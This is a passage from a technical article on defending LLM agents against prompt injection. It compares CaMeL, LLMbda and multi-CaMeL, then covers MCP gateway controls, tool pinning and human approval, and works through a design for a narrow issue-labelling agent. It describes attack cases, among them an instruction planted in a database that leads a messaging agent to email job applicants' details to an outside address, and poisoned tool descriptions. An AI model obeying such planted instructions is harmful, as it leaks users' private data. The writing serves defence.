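Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a larger drop in task completion. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. The rules on data therefore reduce task completion more than the fixed plan does, at least for banking, where most useful actions involve private information. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL also took significantly longer than lightweight filters, and notes that CaMeL's models have to write whole programs, whereas an ordinary agent only picks a tool.

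Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels miss some of what a program reveals through the branches it doesn't take, and that the software around the interpreter can reveal whether a policy blocked a run. Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted or secret values can't influence results where the labels forbid it, apart from what an observer learns from whether a run finishes. Programmers can relax a label only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

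On the banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. This is the strongest 2026 result for a single agent because it combines a proof that the software enforces its labels with a measurement of how well the agent completes tasks. However, the tests covered only one set of simulated tasks, and the proof doesn't show that an owner has chosen the right policy.

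Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents working together: one that coordinates, one that reads a database and one that sends messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent planned an extra email to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

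The system as a whole failed even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Novee's attack on OpenAI's repository exploited a similar gap between workflow stages.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never sees the data. On a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% understates the risk because general attacks rarely hit the weak point. An attack the researchers designed for that weak point worked. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

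These tests ran without any data policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans. Data policies are the part of CaMeL that halved the number of completed tasks in Garby and colleagues' test. All these systems are research software that their developers tested on simulated tasks, whereas GitHub's Agentic Workflows is a released product. In its documentation, GitHub explains the design but does not report how often attackers defeated it.

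### Controls for MCP servers

An MCP gateway sits between the agent and its servers, so it can apply a rule to every call. The simplest rule is a list of permitted tools. In an example from GitHub, the agent may read issues and search code through the GitHub server, and the gateway blocks the tool that deletes a repository. A hijacked agent can't call a blocked tool no matter how the attacker words the request. The gateway also isolates the servers from each other, so a malicious server can't read another server's memory or credentials.

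Per-tool permissions don't prevent harmful combinations of tool calls. An agent may have good reasons to read a private file and to post a public comment, but doing both in one run can leak the file's contents. To detect such combinations, a gateway needs secrecy tags or a rule like Meta's. The draft MCP annotations for trust and sensitivity would provide some of the necessary information.

An approved list of servers keeps unknown authors from supplying tools, provided that somebody checks each server before adding it. It does not protect against a legitimate server that returns text written by an untrusted outsider, as the GitHub server did in Invariant's demonstration.

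Pinning blocks a tool if its description changes after the owner approves it. The gateway stores a fingerprint of the approved description, which is a short code computed from the text, and compares it with the fingerprint of any later description. Pinning would have stopped the WhatsApp attack when the server replaced its harmless description. A digital signature shows who published a description and that nobody has altered it since. A malicious author can sign a poisoned description, and an owner can pin one, so neither method replaces reading the text first. They also don't apply to tool results, which change with each call.

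Pinning also creates work because every legitimate update needs a new approval, and an owner with dozens of tools may start approving updates without reading them. Simple fixed rules can still help a lot, as Pydantic AI showed by refusing to load two tools with the same name.

### Asking a person

When an agent needs all three of the properties in Meta's rule, Meta relies on human approval. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains how an owner can require this approval in Agentic Workflows. The owner attaches a sensitive output to a protected environment, and GitHub holds the change until a named reviewer accepts it. The reviewer judges the finished change, which is safer than approving a run before it starts.

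Approval works only if the reviewer pays attention. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its rule can fail. At the attack rate in Google's Gemini CLI repository, a person who had to approve every label would see about 1,800 requests for each one from an attacked issue. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. Projects should save approval for rare and serious changes, such as merging code or starting a release, and use fixed limits for routine ones.

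The human reviewer also needs to see what matters, and some MCP clients hid long arguments beyond the edge of the approval box. In GitInject's manipulated reviews, the harm was a missing warning, which an approval page can't display. Meta concedes that its rule fits some background tasks badly because waiting for a person defeats their purpose.

### An issue labeller that can only choose a label

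A project can avoid most of these difficulties if the task is narrow enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an "action-selector", an agent that turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. The labeller is close to this design. The paper calls such agents immune to prompt injection, but that is too strong for the labeller, because the issue itself is the request and text planted in it can still influence the choice. The owner can still guarantee that every available choice is tolerable.

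Suppose the maintainers want each new issue to get one of eight labels, such as "bug" or "documentation". They could build the labeller as follows:

1. A new issue starts the workflow. The first job has no repository token and doesn't check out any code. A small program sends the model the maintainers' instructions, the eight labels, and the issue's title and body. The program holds the key to the AI service, and the model has no tools.
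2. The program compares the model's answer with the eight labels. If it matches one exactly, the program passes on that label's number, from 1 to 8. For any other answer it passes on 0. It discards the answer itself and doesn't log it.
3. A second job, a plain script with permission to write to issues, looks up the number in the maintainers' list. It takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event and applies the label. If it receives 0, it leaves the issue for a person.

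The second job never receives text from the model, so a prompt-to-script attack can't work there. It also can't label a different issue, which the flaw in Google's official example allowed.

To see why a hijack can't leak a secret, let x be everything the model reads, s the project's secrets and L the resulting label. The model's answer depends on x and on chance. As long as x contains no secrets and the model has no tool for fetching any,

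P(L | x, s) = P(L | x)

The label's probability distribution is the same whatever the secrets are, so nobody can learn anything about the secrets from the label. The equation holds even if the model follows every instruction the attacker wrote.

The argument fails without the condition on x. If a maintainer pasted a password into the instructions, the model could read it and its choice of label could depend on it. The restricted output would still limit the damage, because the second job receives only one of nine numbers, which carries at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits per issue, far less than a comment. But an attacker can open many issues, so the maintainers still have to keep secrets out of the prompt.

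A ban on "other output" has to cover error messages, logs and status reports, which are easy to miss in a general product. In Agentic Workflows, the owner can limit the agent to eight labels, one request per run and one label per request, and can remove the field in which the agent explains its choice. According to GitHub, the agent can by default also leave a completion message and report missing tools or data, and GitHub opens an issue when a run fails. The owner can switch these off, but the summary of an incomplete run may still include a short reason that the agent wrote. GitHub removes recognised secrets from this text, and the agent's container should hold none, but these protections are weaker than allowing no such text.

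### What the attacker can still do

An attacker could still use a hidden note to get a security report labelled "question", which could delay the maintainers' response. GPT-5.6 Luna followed eight of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed, but in this labeller, each could at worst have mislabelled an issue, which a maintainer can correct with a click once someone notices.

That holds only if the labels have no further effects, so none of the eight should start another workflow or count as an approval. GitHub's author filter, for example, lets owners name labels that raise an issue to the "approved" level. If the labeller could apply one of those labels, other agents could trust a stranger's issue as if a maintainer had written it.

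An attacker can also waste money or stop the labeller from answering. The program should cap the length of the issue text and the answer. GitHub also lets owners limit how many runs one user can start within a set period. If the model returns nothing useful, the issue waits for a person, as it would without the agent.

The maintainers give up some convenience, because this labeller can't search for duplicates, ask the reporter a question or explain its choice. They can restore the search without weakening the argument about secrets if the tool reads only public issues, because it then adds only public text to x. If the labeller also had to name the duplicate, the script would have to check that the issue number it gave belonged to an existing public issue. Questions and explanations are harder to allow safely because they need free text, which an attacker could use to post misleading advice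 under the project's name.

A coding agent can't be restricted in this way, because its useful output is code. Its owner can keep keys out of its container, limit its network access and have a separate job open the pull request. But a hijacker could still influence the code, so the project has to test and review it as it would a stranger's contribution.
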